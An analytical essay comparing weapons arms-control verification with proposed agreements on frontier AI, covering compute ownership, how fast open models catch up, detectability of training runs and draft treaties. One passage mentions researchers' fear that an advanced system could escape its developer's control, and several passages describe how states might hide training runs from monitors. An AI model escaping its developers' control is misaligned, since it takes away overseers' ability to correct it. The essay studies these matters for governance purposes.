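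Integration depends on how many different jobs a technology does and, because cheap technologies spread, on how much each additional unit costs. The study grades integration separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors at a drone factory, for example, may learn about many military drones besides the banned type, and about a company's commercial designs.

Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look reveals more secrets when integration is high. Combining the two variables gives four predictions.

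| Technology | Prediction | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, low integration | Best prospects for agreement | 2: long-range rockets since 1970, space technology before 1970 | Agreements on both |
| Hard to distinguish, low integration | Agreements with close inspection or a narrow scope | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but not on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
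| Easy to distinguish, high integration | Agreements with limited inspection or none | 16, including warships, aircraft and artillery | Many agreements |
| Hard to distinguish, high integration | A "dead zone" where agreement is nearly impossible | 5: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970, biotechnology since 1953 | Only the Biological Weapons Convention |

To protect states' secrets, many agreements on highly integrated weapons relied on intelligence alone, while others confined inspectors to particular places. The Korean armistice, for example, let inspectors count weapons only at designated ports of entry. These methods were often good enough because weapons such as tanks look different from civilian equipment such as tractors.

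The dead zone is the paper's most important prediction, and the paper predicts that military AI will end up there too. But for some technologies in the zone, it is hard to tell whether dual use prevented a treaty or governments just didn't want one. For example, few governments have ever wanted to limit motor vehicles.

Coe and Vaynman mention a drastic option that their model leaves aside, which is to ban a technology's civilian uses along with its military ones. The great powers of the 1920s could have banned all motor vehicles, and then nobody would have needed to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but the cost to the economy would have been absurd. That cost is much lower for a technology with few civilian uses, which is another reason integration matters.

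### How the study grades the three weapons

The study rates civilian and military nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. A weapons programme can take the same steps as a civilian one until quite late, and once a state has enough fissile material it can build a bomb quickly.

But the study rates nuclear technology's integration as low in both the armed forces and the economy. Reactors and enrichment plants are expensive and have few uses beyond electricity, explosives and medical or industrial isotopes. Most are also well separated from other military and industrial sites, so an inspector who sees everything in an enrichment plant learns very little about a country's tanks. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but Vaynman and Volpe found no sign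 that the officials feared for military secrets outside the nuclear programme.

This explanation works best for fissile material. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production takes a few large plants, while weapons work is small and could go on at many military bases, where inspectors would see much else. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed this pattern, with thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. But low integration doesn't make inspections safe. Iran now fears that inspectors' reports will be used to choose targets, and a state that expects its nuclear sites to be bombed has plenty to lose from revealing them, even if inspectors see nothing else.

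Military and civilian chemical technology are also hard to tell apart. Sarin is a clear, colourless, odourless liquid, and so is the antifreeze ethylene glycol. The same plant may be able to make both pesticides and nerve agents. Armies kept chemical weapons in special units with a narrow range of tasks, so the study rates military integration as low. Civilian integration is very high because the chemical industry makes over 70,000 substances and supplies nearly every other industry.

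The study divides biotechnology into two periods at 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart in both periods, because the same microbe can be used for a vaccine or a weapon and the laboratories look alike. Military integration stays low throughout, while civilian integration rises from low to high. Scientists learned to move genes between organisms in 1973, American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982, and by 2000 there were more than 125.

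Chemical technology and modern biotechnology therefore have identical grades, yet Vaynman and Volpe put chemistry among the technologies that states can inspect and biology in the dead zone. They attribute this to differences between the two industries. By the 1990s the chemical industry was mature, had relatively few valuable secrets left, and was used to government inspectors. Biotechnology companies were making new discoveries and guarded them closely. This explanation fits how the two industries behaved during the negotiations, but it comes from the history of the talks, since identical grades can't explain different outcomes.

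It also leaves out military secrets, which mattered for both chemical and biological weapons. In 1984 the office of the US defense secretary supported unimpeded chemical inspections at all military and government-owned sites. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the intelligence agencies objected that the Soviet Union could get into unrelated secret facilities just by making a complaint. According to a history of the Soviet biological weapons programme cited by Coe and Vaynman, the United States turned down stronger monitoring of biological weapons mainly to protect its own biodefence work. The military evidently had secrets to protect even where military integration was low.

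### The missile freeze and the missile limits

Comparing the three weapons can't separate the effect of dual use from the effect of the number of capable states, because both factors differ between weapons. The study's best evidence comes from cases where the United States and the Soviet Union were the only parties and the technology changed.

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed freezing American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers at existing levels. Missiles and space rockets were often the same machines, which complicated the proposal. A modified Soviet R-7 missile had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and American Atlas missiles had carried astronauts into orbit. American intelligence reported in 1962 that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites.

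A freeze on missiles would therefore have needed inspectors in the space programme. The American plan would have required both countries to declare their factories for missiles and space boosters, announce every launch, let observers see the rocket beforehand, and explain what each booster was for, so that neither could stockpile spare boosters and turn them into missiles. The Soviet Union refused. American officials privately doubted that they could accept the plan too, since inspections might reveal details of their warheads.

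By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets had come to be kept and launched differently. Missiles sat in hardened silos, ready to fire at short notice, while space rockets stood on open pads at well-known sites, where crews spent days preparing them and waited for good weather. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and SALT I, which limited missile silos and submarine tubes, did not require any.

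Coe and Vaynman explain the same change differently, which is a little awkward because Vaynman co-wrote both studies. In the earlier study, they argue that better satellites made SALT I possible. In the later one, Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets became easier to tell apart independently of any improvement in the cameras. The 1962 report partly supports the later argument, because American analysts had already found the main Soviet space facilities and still couldn't separate the two programmes.

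The two explanations fit together fairly well, because a better camera helps most when there is a visible difference to photograph. But a freeze in 1964 would also have locked the Soviet Union into having fewer weapons than the United States, whereas by 1972 it had caught up. The comparison therefore shows that dual use made a freeze harder to verify, but not that the Soviet Union would have signed one if the rockets had looked different.

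### The anti-satellite talks

Space technology changed in the opposite direction. In 1967 the two governments joined the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no inspections of satellites or launches. Each satellite then did one job, which its orbit and radio signals often revealed. American officials were confident they would notice a violation large enough to matter. They also saw little reason for anyone to cheat, since a missile was a cheaper and better way to deliver a bomb.

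After 1970, satellites began to do several jobs at once, for both armies and businesses. Spacecraft also became able to manoeuvre and dock with each other, which lets them approach a satellite to repair it or to destroy it.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first round, Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans said it was a civilian craft but struggled to find a way to prove it. They also worried that Soviet spacecraft could be used as weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a country could develop an anti-satellite weapon "under the guise" of ordinary docking. Inspectors might have settled such questions, but by then both armed forces depended on satellites for navigation, communications and finding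 targets, so a close look at a satellite could reveal a great deal about how its owner would fight.

Given the timing, bad relations can't easily explain why the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons. The two presidents signed SALT II in June 1979, while the anti-satellite talks were making no progress, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan did not end the thaw until that December. In the last round of talks, the two governments failed to agree on satellites during the same years in which they agreed to inspect each other's missiles.

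The verification problems were real, but self-interest may also help explain why the talks on space weapons failed. The Soviet Union was testing anti-satellite weapons by the mid-1970s, and the United States successfully tested its own in 1985. Reagan also wanted a missile defence partly based in space. A government that hopes to build a weapon can find verification problems a convenient reason not to ban it.

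### The weak points of the study

The study's grades are judgements, because no instrument measures distinguishability, and the researchers already knew which technologies had ended up with a treaty when they graded them. They published their reasoning for every case, so readers can dispute individual grades. But the grades are only high or low, so they leave out large differences between technologies with the same grade. Uranium enrichment and vaccine production both count as hard to distinguish, even though centrifuge plants are few and enriched uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find.

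The date of the change in biotechnology is also doubtful. The study puts it in 1953, but says the development that mattered for industry was genetic engineering, which took off in 1973. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, fits the theory badly with either date. If the change came in 1973, the convention belongs with the low-integration technologies, for which the theory predicts either close inspection or a narrow agreement. But the convention bans a whole class of weapons and has no inspectors.

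Vaynman and Volpe count the Biological Weapons Convention as "moderate" support for the dead zone, where they predicted that agreement would be nearly impossible. They argue that the convention's lack of verification made it a poor treaty, and that the United States might have been no worse off without it. This is generous to their theory, because nearly every state has joined. The long failure to add inspections supports the theory much better than the treaty itself does.

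The model explains more simply why governments signed. Suppose a new weapon is worth only 2 units more than getting caught, with the other numbers as before. The temptation to cheat is then −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = −0.02. A government would expect to lose by working in secret, so the deal holds even without detection. President Nixon's advisers saw germ weapons roughly this way. The Soviet leadership valued them much more highly, so only a real chance of detection could have kept it to its promise, and there was hardly any. The Outer Space Treaty also relied on a low temptation to cheat, but no country is known to have broken it by putting a nuclear weapon in orbit.

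The study also deliberately did not test the number of states involved, so its results can't show that the number is unimportant. It acknowledges that the effect of technology may depend on how many states are negotiating. The cases where the number stayed at two help isolate the effect of technology, but they all come from one Cold War rivalry in which each side had huge intelligence services watching the other. Two smaller countries without satellites might have found it hard to verify even a missile silo.

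### Numbers and dual use side by side

The grades for distinguishability and integration in this table are the study's. The column on capable states refers to the time of the negotiations.

| Agreement | Capable states | Distinguishability | Integration (military / civilian) | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Few | High | Low / low | National technical means |
| New START, 2010 | Few | High | Low / low | National technical means and each other's inspectors |
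| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Few, with more expected | Low | Low / low | IAEA |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Many | Low | Low / high | OPCW |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Many | Low | Low / high | None |
| Anti-satellite talks, 1978–89 | Few | Low | High / high | No agreement |

The number of states capable of building a weapon helps explain which states had to take part in a treaty and whether its rules could be unequal. It explains little about inspections, and it can't explain why two governments that limited missiles failed to limit anti-satellite weapons.

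Distinguishability is a better explanation. Satellites were enough to verify SALT I because missile silos have no civilian use, while the NPT needed inspectors because enrichment plants do. But distinguishability doesn't explain why New START needed inspectors, since countries in 2010 could easily tell a missile from a space rocket. Its inspectors counted warheads, which are hard to monitor because they are easy to hide, even though they are purely military.

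Military integration sets the anti-satellite talks apart from everything else in the table, and is a plausible reason why inspections couldn't save them. Civilian integration better explains what form inspections take than whether states accept them. The IAEA tracks a few materials through a small industry, while the OPCW has to deal with thousands of ordinary factories. The OPCW's managed access and tonnage thresholds are largely concessions made to get inspectors in.

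None of the columns distinguishes the chemical convention from the biological one. Moscow's change of mind about foreign inspectors explains part of the difference between them, but not why the biological protocol failed in 2001. The industries involved and the secrecy of biodefence work help explain that failure. It also matters that inspectors can check a chemical plant's records against its stocks, while the same check tells them very little about microbes, because microbes reproduce. A grade of "low" doesn't show this difference.

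## How frontier AI compares on numbers and dual use

Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, but within a year many organisations can run one about as capable. The number of actors therefore depends on the stage, from designing chips to running a finished model.

| Stage | Who is there in 2026 | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Designing advanced AI chips | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | United States, China |
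| Owning most of the chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States |
| Training at the frontier | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | United States, with Google DeepMind run from London |
| Training some months behind | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and a few others | Mostly China |
| Running a model whose weights are public | Probably thousands of organisations | Most countries |

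### Who can train a frontier model first

The five chip designers are those that the research group Epoch AI tracks. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the American designs, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands, so no country makes the best chips alone. Huawei relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC for volume production, according to SemiAnalysis.

By Epoch AI's count, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes computing power rented abroad and chips smuggled past American export controls. One estimate is that smugglers moved more than 100,000 chips in 2024, but closing the gap would take millions.

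Companies that train AI models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately from ownership, in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
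| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Epoch AI estimates that these five together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Other companies use the rest for many purposes, and some of them have enough hardware for a large training run but have never tried one at the frontier. As with nuclear weapons, more actors are capable of building frontier AI than have built it.

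China is a capable state under any reasonable definition. Developers measure training compute in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that republishes Epoch AI's data, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 of them 100 days. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and could in theory finish that run in five weeks.

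Huawei's chips may fall short of their rated speed in practice, and the newest American sites have far more computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The largest site by power, which Amazon and Anthropic run at New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with an average of 800 for San Diego (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). Few companies can pay for a site that large, so few can be first to build the most advanced AI.

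American export policy also affects the count. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would have more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Without these exports, China's main shortage is fast memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable fast memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows from nearly threefold to ninefold.

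### How soon others catch up

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag of six to seven months for cyber skills, and FutureSearch reports that a US government evaluation placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

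Lambert (2026) points out in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single figure can't show how the gap varies by skill, since open models may match the leaders on some skills and not on others. The comparisons also cover only released models, so a developer with a stronger model in-house is further ahead than the comparisons show. Even so, the lag is short by the standards of weapons history. Even with the help of spies, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.

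Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open-weight models, stay this close even though Chinese companies own only about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power. Smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation (training one model on the answers of a stronger one) may each explain part of it. Either way, restricting chips seems to be a weaker control than restricting fissile material, because a developer with a fraction of the leaders' chips can still make a model only slightly behind theirs, while a state can't make a bomb with a twentieth of the plutonium it needs.

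Running an open model takes far less hardware than training it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). At one byte each, they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Thirty-five H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could just hold them, and a working system would need a few more. Someone with a laptop doesn't have that much hardware, but it is well within reach of a university, a medium-sized company or almost any government.

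### Copying and cheaper training

AI capability spreads partly because people copy model weights. A developer can't recall weights once it has published them. Someone could also steal closed weights and have the finished model without paying for the training run. Nuclear espionage never gave the thief a finished weapon. Soviet spies obtained the American bomb design, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make its own plutonium.

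Secrecy may not hold for long either. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study of the Manhattan Project by the philosopher Toby Ord, who concludes that key ideas about AI would leak even under security as tight as Los Alamos had. Leaked ideas are less useful to rivals than model weights, but they help rivals train their own models sooner.

Capability also spreads because training gets cheaper. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a level that first took C operations takes:

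C ÷ rᵗ

If r is 3 and the original run took 10²⁶ operations, the same capability takes 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, three years later. The threefold rate is an assumption, and small differences in it compound quickly, so the table also gives a slower and a faster rate. Its last column uses 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

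| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after three years | H100s for a 100-day run | Time until the level needs less than 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 2.1 years |
| Fivefold | 8 × 10²³ | 230 | 1.4 years |

Leading developers benefit from the same efficiency gains, and they keep buying more chips. Training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). At that rate, a frontier run becomes 64 times as large in three years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, matching the old frontier run would then take a 27th of the compute it originally used. The new frontier run would use about 1,700 times as much compute as someone would need to match the old one.

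The group at the frontier can stay small while the group that has passed any fixed level of capability keeps growing. For some dangers, passing a fixed level matters more than being at the frontier. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is no less dangerous because a better model exists, although better models may also help with defence.

### Three parts of AI on the two scales

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI as a whole to be hard to distinguish from civilian AI and highly integrated in both realms, which would put it in their dead zone. But the parts of frontier AI differ a good deal, and an agreement could apply to only one of them. These grades come from applying their criteria to each part.

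| Part | Distinguishability | Integration | Closest weapon technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Low, but large sites are easy to find | High in civilian life, rising in the armed forces | Uranium enrichment |
| A large training run | Low as to purpose, better as to size | Low if the site does nothing else, otherwise high | Underground nuclear tests |
| A finished model | Low | High in civilian life, rising in the armed forces | Modern biotechnology |

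Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI has used satellite images and building permits to find 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. By comparison, about 5,000 chemical plants are open to OPCW inspection. But an analyst can't tell from a photograph of a data centre whether a bank or an air force is using the chips inside. Enrichment plants pose the same problem, which the IAEA addresses by sending inspectors inside.

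Inspectors would see much more in a data centre than in an enrichment plant. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that the same cluster may handle research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military work. An inspector could also learn from its records how fast a state can mobilise computing power. The cluster's owner and user may be rival companies. According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1 but Anthropic uses it. Data centres are more like chemical plants in how much they would reveal to inspectors, and the OPCW had to accept managed access at chemical plants.

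The comparison between chips and uranium also has limits. According to Hatz's review, chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. They also aren't used up, so in that respect a chip is more like a centrifuge than the uranium inside it. A centrifuge that inspectors miss can keep enriching uranium for years, and a hidden chip can likewise be used for one training run after another.

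A training run resembles a weapons test because it has a start, an end and a size. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a ban on underground nuclear tests, partly because seismologists couldn't always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Daley recalls that the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Small training runs are similarly easy to confuse with other computing. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but only where the operator was cooperating. Nobody has tested it systematically against an operator trying to disguise the work.

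Daley's description of a large frontier run as "a reasonably visible industrial event" is fair for the biggest runs, but even runs on tens of thousands of chips may be hard to detect. OpenAI's figures imply about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the 29,000 chips in the earlier example would draw about 32 megawatts. Epoch AI mostly tracks sites that will reach 100 megawatts or more and finds smaller ones harder to spot. After three years of threefold annual savings, the same capability would need only about one megawatt. A training run also produces no shock wave that foreign sensors could pick up, unlike an underground explosion.

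Recognising a training run also doesn't reveal its purpose, because a company can sell the same model to hospitals and to an army. An agreement could avoid having to determine each run's purpose by covering every run above a certain size, but civilian users would bear much of the burden. Coe and Vaynman mention a stricter option, which is to ban civilian uses along with military ones.

The finished model is the hardest part of frontier AI to control. The same model can draft a contract or look for flaws in a power company's software, depending on what the user asks, so switching from civilian to military use can take minutes. Like a microbe, a model needs very little space, and anyone with one copy can make more. An inspector who watched a government delete a model could not know whether it was the last copy.

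Using a model on a large scale takes many chips. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, reports that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia just to answer its users' requests. A government that wanted to run millions of copies at once would need a similar site, which outsiders could probably find, but a small group that wanted one copy for one attack would not need such a site.

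### Are the obstacles insurmountable?

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to meet "insurmountable challenges". In their view, any sign that a system is military will be deep in its code, and governments will refuse to show the code because similar algorithms will run many of their other weapons and products. They suggest that states agree on how AI may be used rather than who may have it, although governments could then respond only after the damage was done.

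This forecast goes beyond their data. They left out components such as microprocessors and technologies that merely improve other weapons. The second exclusion would probably have applied to AI, which they describe as an enabling technology.

The nuclear case offers some hope for AI. States accepted inspections of fissile material, an input to the bomb, and proposals to monitor chips would also control an input. Chips would be harder to control, though, because data centres serve much of the economy, while enrichment plants are a niche industry.

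Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful about a narrower problem, monitoring the training of models on thousands of specialised chips. For each likely objection, Baker looks for a nuclear treaty that dealt with an equally serious difficulty. For example, states may worry about revealing where their data centres are, but Washington and Moscow told each other the locations of their missile bases. Baker also found no known major failure in the strongest version of each kind of nuclear verification, though weaker versions had missed secret programmes.

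The conclusion depends on engineers first developing ways to check chips without exposing the work on them, and on governments starting with a limited system they can expand later. Baker concedes that governments currently treat AI security as a fairly low priority and will tolerate less inconvenience for it.

Daley's argument shows a weakness in taking the objections one at a time, which is that the problems can make each other worse. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves doubts about compliance. Opponents of the treaty use those doubts to demand more access, and that makes the fear of espionage worse. Better AI tools for analysing the evidence can speed up this cycle, because the tools that find a violation can also extract secrets from the same data. Past treaties may have handled each problem separately, but that doesn't show that one treaty could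 handle them all together.

Some of the disagreement arises because Vaynman and Volpe mostly discuss military uses of AI, while Baker discusses how developers make large models. They could both be right. Governments might then be able to limit the largest training runs but still have no way to check what one another's armies do with the models they are allowed to have.

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and rates it less favourable for coordination on most of them. The ratings are Dasdan's own judgement, but two of them add to the usual list of differences. AI has no obvious substitute, whereas armies that gave up poison gas still had conventional explosives. Governments also boast about having a leading AI industry but are ashamed of making nerve agents.

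### Choosing an analogy

Vermeer (2024), in the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, argues that the right model depends on what kind of AI emerges. Something like the nuclear system could suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor. Genetic engineering is a better guide if AI is dangerous but cheap, and the internet is a better guide if the risks are small.

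Vermeer treats these as alternative futures, but the same capability could pass from one to another. The nuclear description fits a model quite well when a company first trains it, but the genetic engineering description fits better a few years later, when a thousand chips are enough to reproduce it. Biologists relied heavily on shared norms, with mixed results. In the 1970s they all observed a voluntary pause on certain DNA experiments, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies despite Chinese regulations and warnings from other scientists.

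The American government tried to stop strong encryption software from spreading abroad and failed, partly because the software was easy to copy and partly because American law protects free speech. Given that failure, Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any plan that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and argues that critics of the analogy often miss its purpose. The analogy gives people a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and can warn people off bad ideas. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. China would probably respond similarly to an AI agreement that freezes the current ranking.

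This is a good reason to study nuclear history but a weaker reason to copy nuclear institutions, because an analogy can help people think even if a treaty based on it would fail. Hatz also selected works that examine the nuclear record closely and make recommendations for AI, so the sample probably leans towards people who already found the comparison helpful.

### Money, companies and disputed danger

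Nuclear power has always been a small part of the economy, while American investment in AI data centres and related equipment reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, twice its previous share, according to Epoch AI. The chemical industry is the closer precedent, since its companies also had a lot to lose. But the chemical convention barely restricted what they sold. A cap on training would limit the AI product itself, so AI companies would have much stronger reasons to oppose it than chemical companies had to oppose the convention.

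Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments built the bomb. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, put this first among the differences from nuclear weapons and worry that companies may undervalue national interests. A treaty is still possible because governments can bind companies through national law, as they did for the OPCW, but negotiators depend on companies for much of their technical knowledge.

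Fujimoto and Benz also point to speed. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current working group on biological weapons is in its fourth year of talks. If the computing trend lasted four years, which is far from certain, the record would grow more than a hundredfold during talks of that length.

Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is. The effects of an atomic bomb were clear after Hiroshima, and soldiers had seen what gas did long before diplomats banned it. Vermeer notes that scenarios for an AI catastrophe still lack the detail that nuclear planners had. A government that doubts the danger will see little benefit in restraint, and in Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal with a smaller benefit requires a better chance of detecting cheating.

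Frontier AI may also endanger its own developer. Many researchers fear that a very advanced system could escape its developer's control, whereas a nuclear weapon doesn't act on its own. Dasdan argues that this risk gives even the likely winner of a race a reason to slow down. The argument works only if the leaders believe the risk outweighs what they expect to gain, and Dasdan acknowledges that they may not.

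The leader may hope for a lasting advantage instead. The American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, and both superpowers later accepted limits when neither could expect to escape retaliation. Daley thinks Washington and Beijing could plausibly agree to warn each other about large training runs only if neither expects a temporary lead to become permanent. If the United States thought it was a year away from a decisive lead, it would have little reason to let Chinese monitors follow its progress.

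Other developers lag only a short way behind the frontier, which is some evidence against a permanent lead, at least with current models. The lag might grow if a future system could speed up its owner's research enough to leave everyone else behind. For now, rapid catching-up makes a bargain more attractive to the leader, who has less of a monopoly to give up. It also leaves the United States and China only a short time in which an agreement between them would cover nearly everyone with the capability.

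## Proposed AI agreements and the treaties they copy

Most people who draft agreements for frontier AI borrow from weapons treaties, though not all from the same ones. The main proposals are a deal between two powers, a worldwide ban with inspectors, an exchange of technology for restraint, and a set of promises without verification.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who must join | Who checks | Closest treaty |
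|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of large training runs | Only undeclared runs | United States and China | A joint secretariat | New START's exchange of data |
| Ban on superintelligence | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | United States and China first, then every state | American and Chinese inspectors, and a technical body | Non-Proliferation Treaty and Chemical Weapons Convention |
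| Chips for Peace | Unsafe frontier development | United States and its allies first | Mainly national regulators | The NPT's promise of nuclear energy |
| Paris Call | Nothing precise | Any willing state or company | Nobody | Biological Weapons Convention |

### Advance notice of large training runs

Daley describes a simple case in which the United States and China must tell each other in advance about any training run above an agreed size. Both can train whatever they like as long as they declare it and accept monitoring. Each side gets some warning of what the other is building, so neither has to react in a panic to a surprise. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1988, when they promised to notify each other before launching long-range missiles. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep giving these notifications.

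Under Daley's proposal, national law would require AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large data centres to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run by both governments would compare these records with lists of chips. If they didn't match, the secretariat would ask for managed access, as the OPCW does at chemical plants. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

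Daley limits the case to two parties for simplicity, and says a real agreement would also need the countries that host advanced chips and cloud services. Covering every large run avoids the need to separate military AI from civilian AI. But the monitors would still be looking into data centres also used for secret work, which is where Daley's feedback loop starts.

Suppose China agrees to report only the total computing at each site every month. American analysts could compare the totals with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and published papers, and might work out how often a Chinese laboratory starts a big experiment or how much of the country's hardware is out of service. They would also keep the data, so Beijing has to consider what better AI tools could extract from it in five years. It therefore cuts its reports to one figure a quarter. American officials are now less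 sure that China isn't splitting a large training run into small ones, and opponents in Congress say nobody can verify the agreement. Washington asks for more access, which makes Beijing more suspicious.

During the nuclear test ban talks, critics pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was a real possibility, but it depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the digging and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents of the ban chose the assumptions most favourable to cheating and treated any remaining risk as unacceptable. It is hard to tell whether such opponents are sincere or just want to kill the deal. Daley expects the same argument about AI. Engineers can estimate the chance of catching a training run of a given size, but only politicians can decide whether that chance is good enough.

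Daley's main remedy is monitoring that separates information about compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this works across a whole agreement against a hostile government. Daley also wants the two countries to test evasion methods together before their positions harden. Scientists took two decades to do this for the nuclear test ban. Daley expects these measures to slow the loop but not stop it.

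The agreement could also fail because the warning comes too late. If an undeclared training run at Huawei's Horinger site takes five weeks and the secretariat takes six to notice it, argue about it and get inside, the model will already exist and someone may have copied it. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it do more calculation for each answer, without a new training run that would have to be declared.

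### A ban with inspectors

A much more ambitious proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence (AI far better than people at every kind of thinking) could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on the precedents for each.

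The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, about a five-hundredth of the estimated total for Grok 4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need permission, and smaller ones don't. People can keep using existing models, even those far above the limit, but can't train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

To enforce this, governments would track the chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Each government would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, with serial numbers where the chips have them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. New START tracked missiles in much the same way.

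A company that wanted to do a medium-sized run would hand over its code and give supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse.

The draft partly addresses the dual-use problem by having inspectors allow only slow connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections than running one, so a data centre with slow cables can answer users' questions but can't easily train a new model. Inspectors can then tell the permitted use from the banned one by the hardware, whereas arms controllers had to wait for missiles and space rockets to become distinguishable. Training may not always need such fast connections, though. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers scattered across continents,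 over ordinary internet connections.

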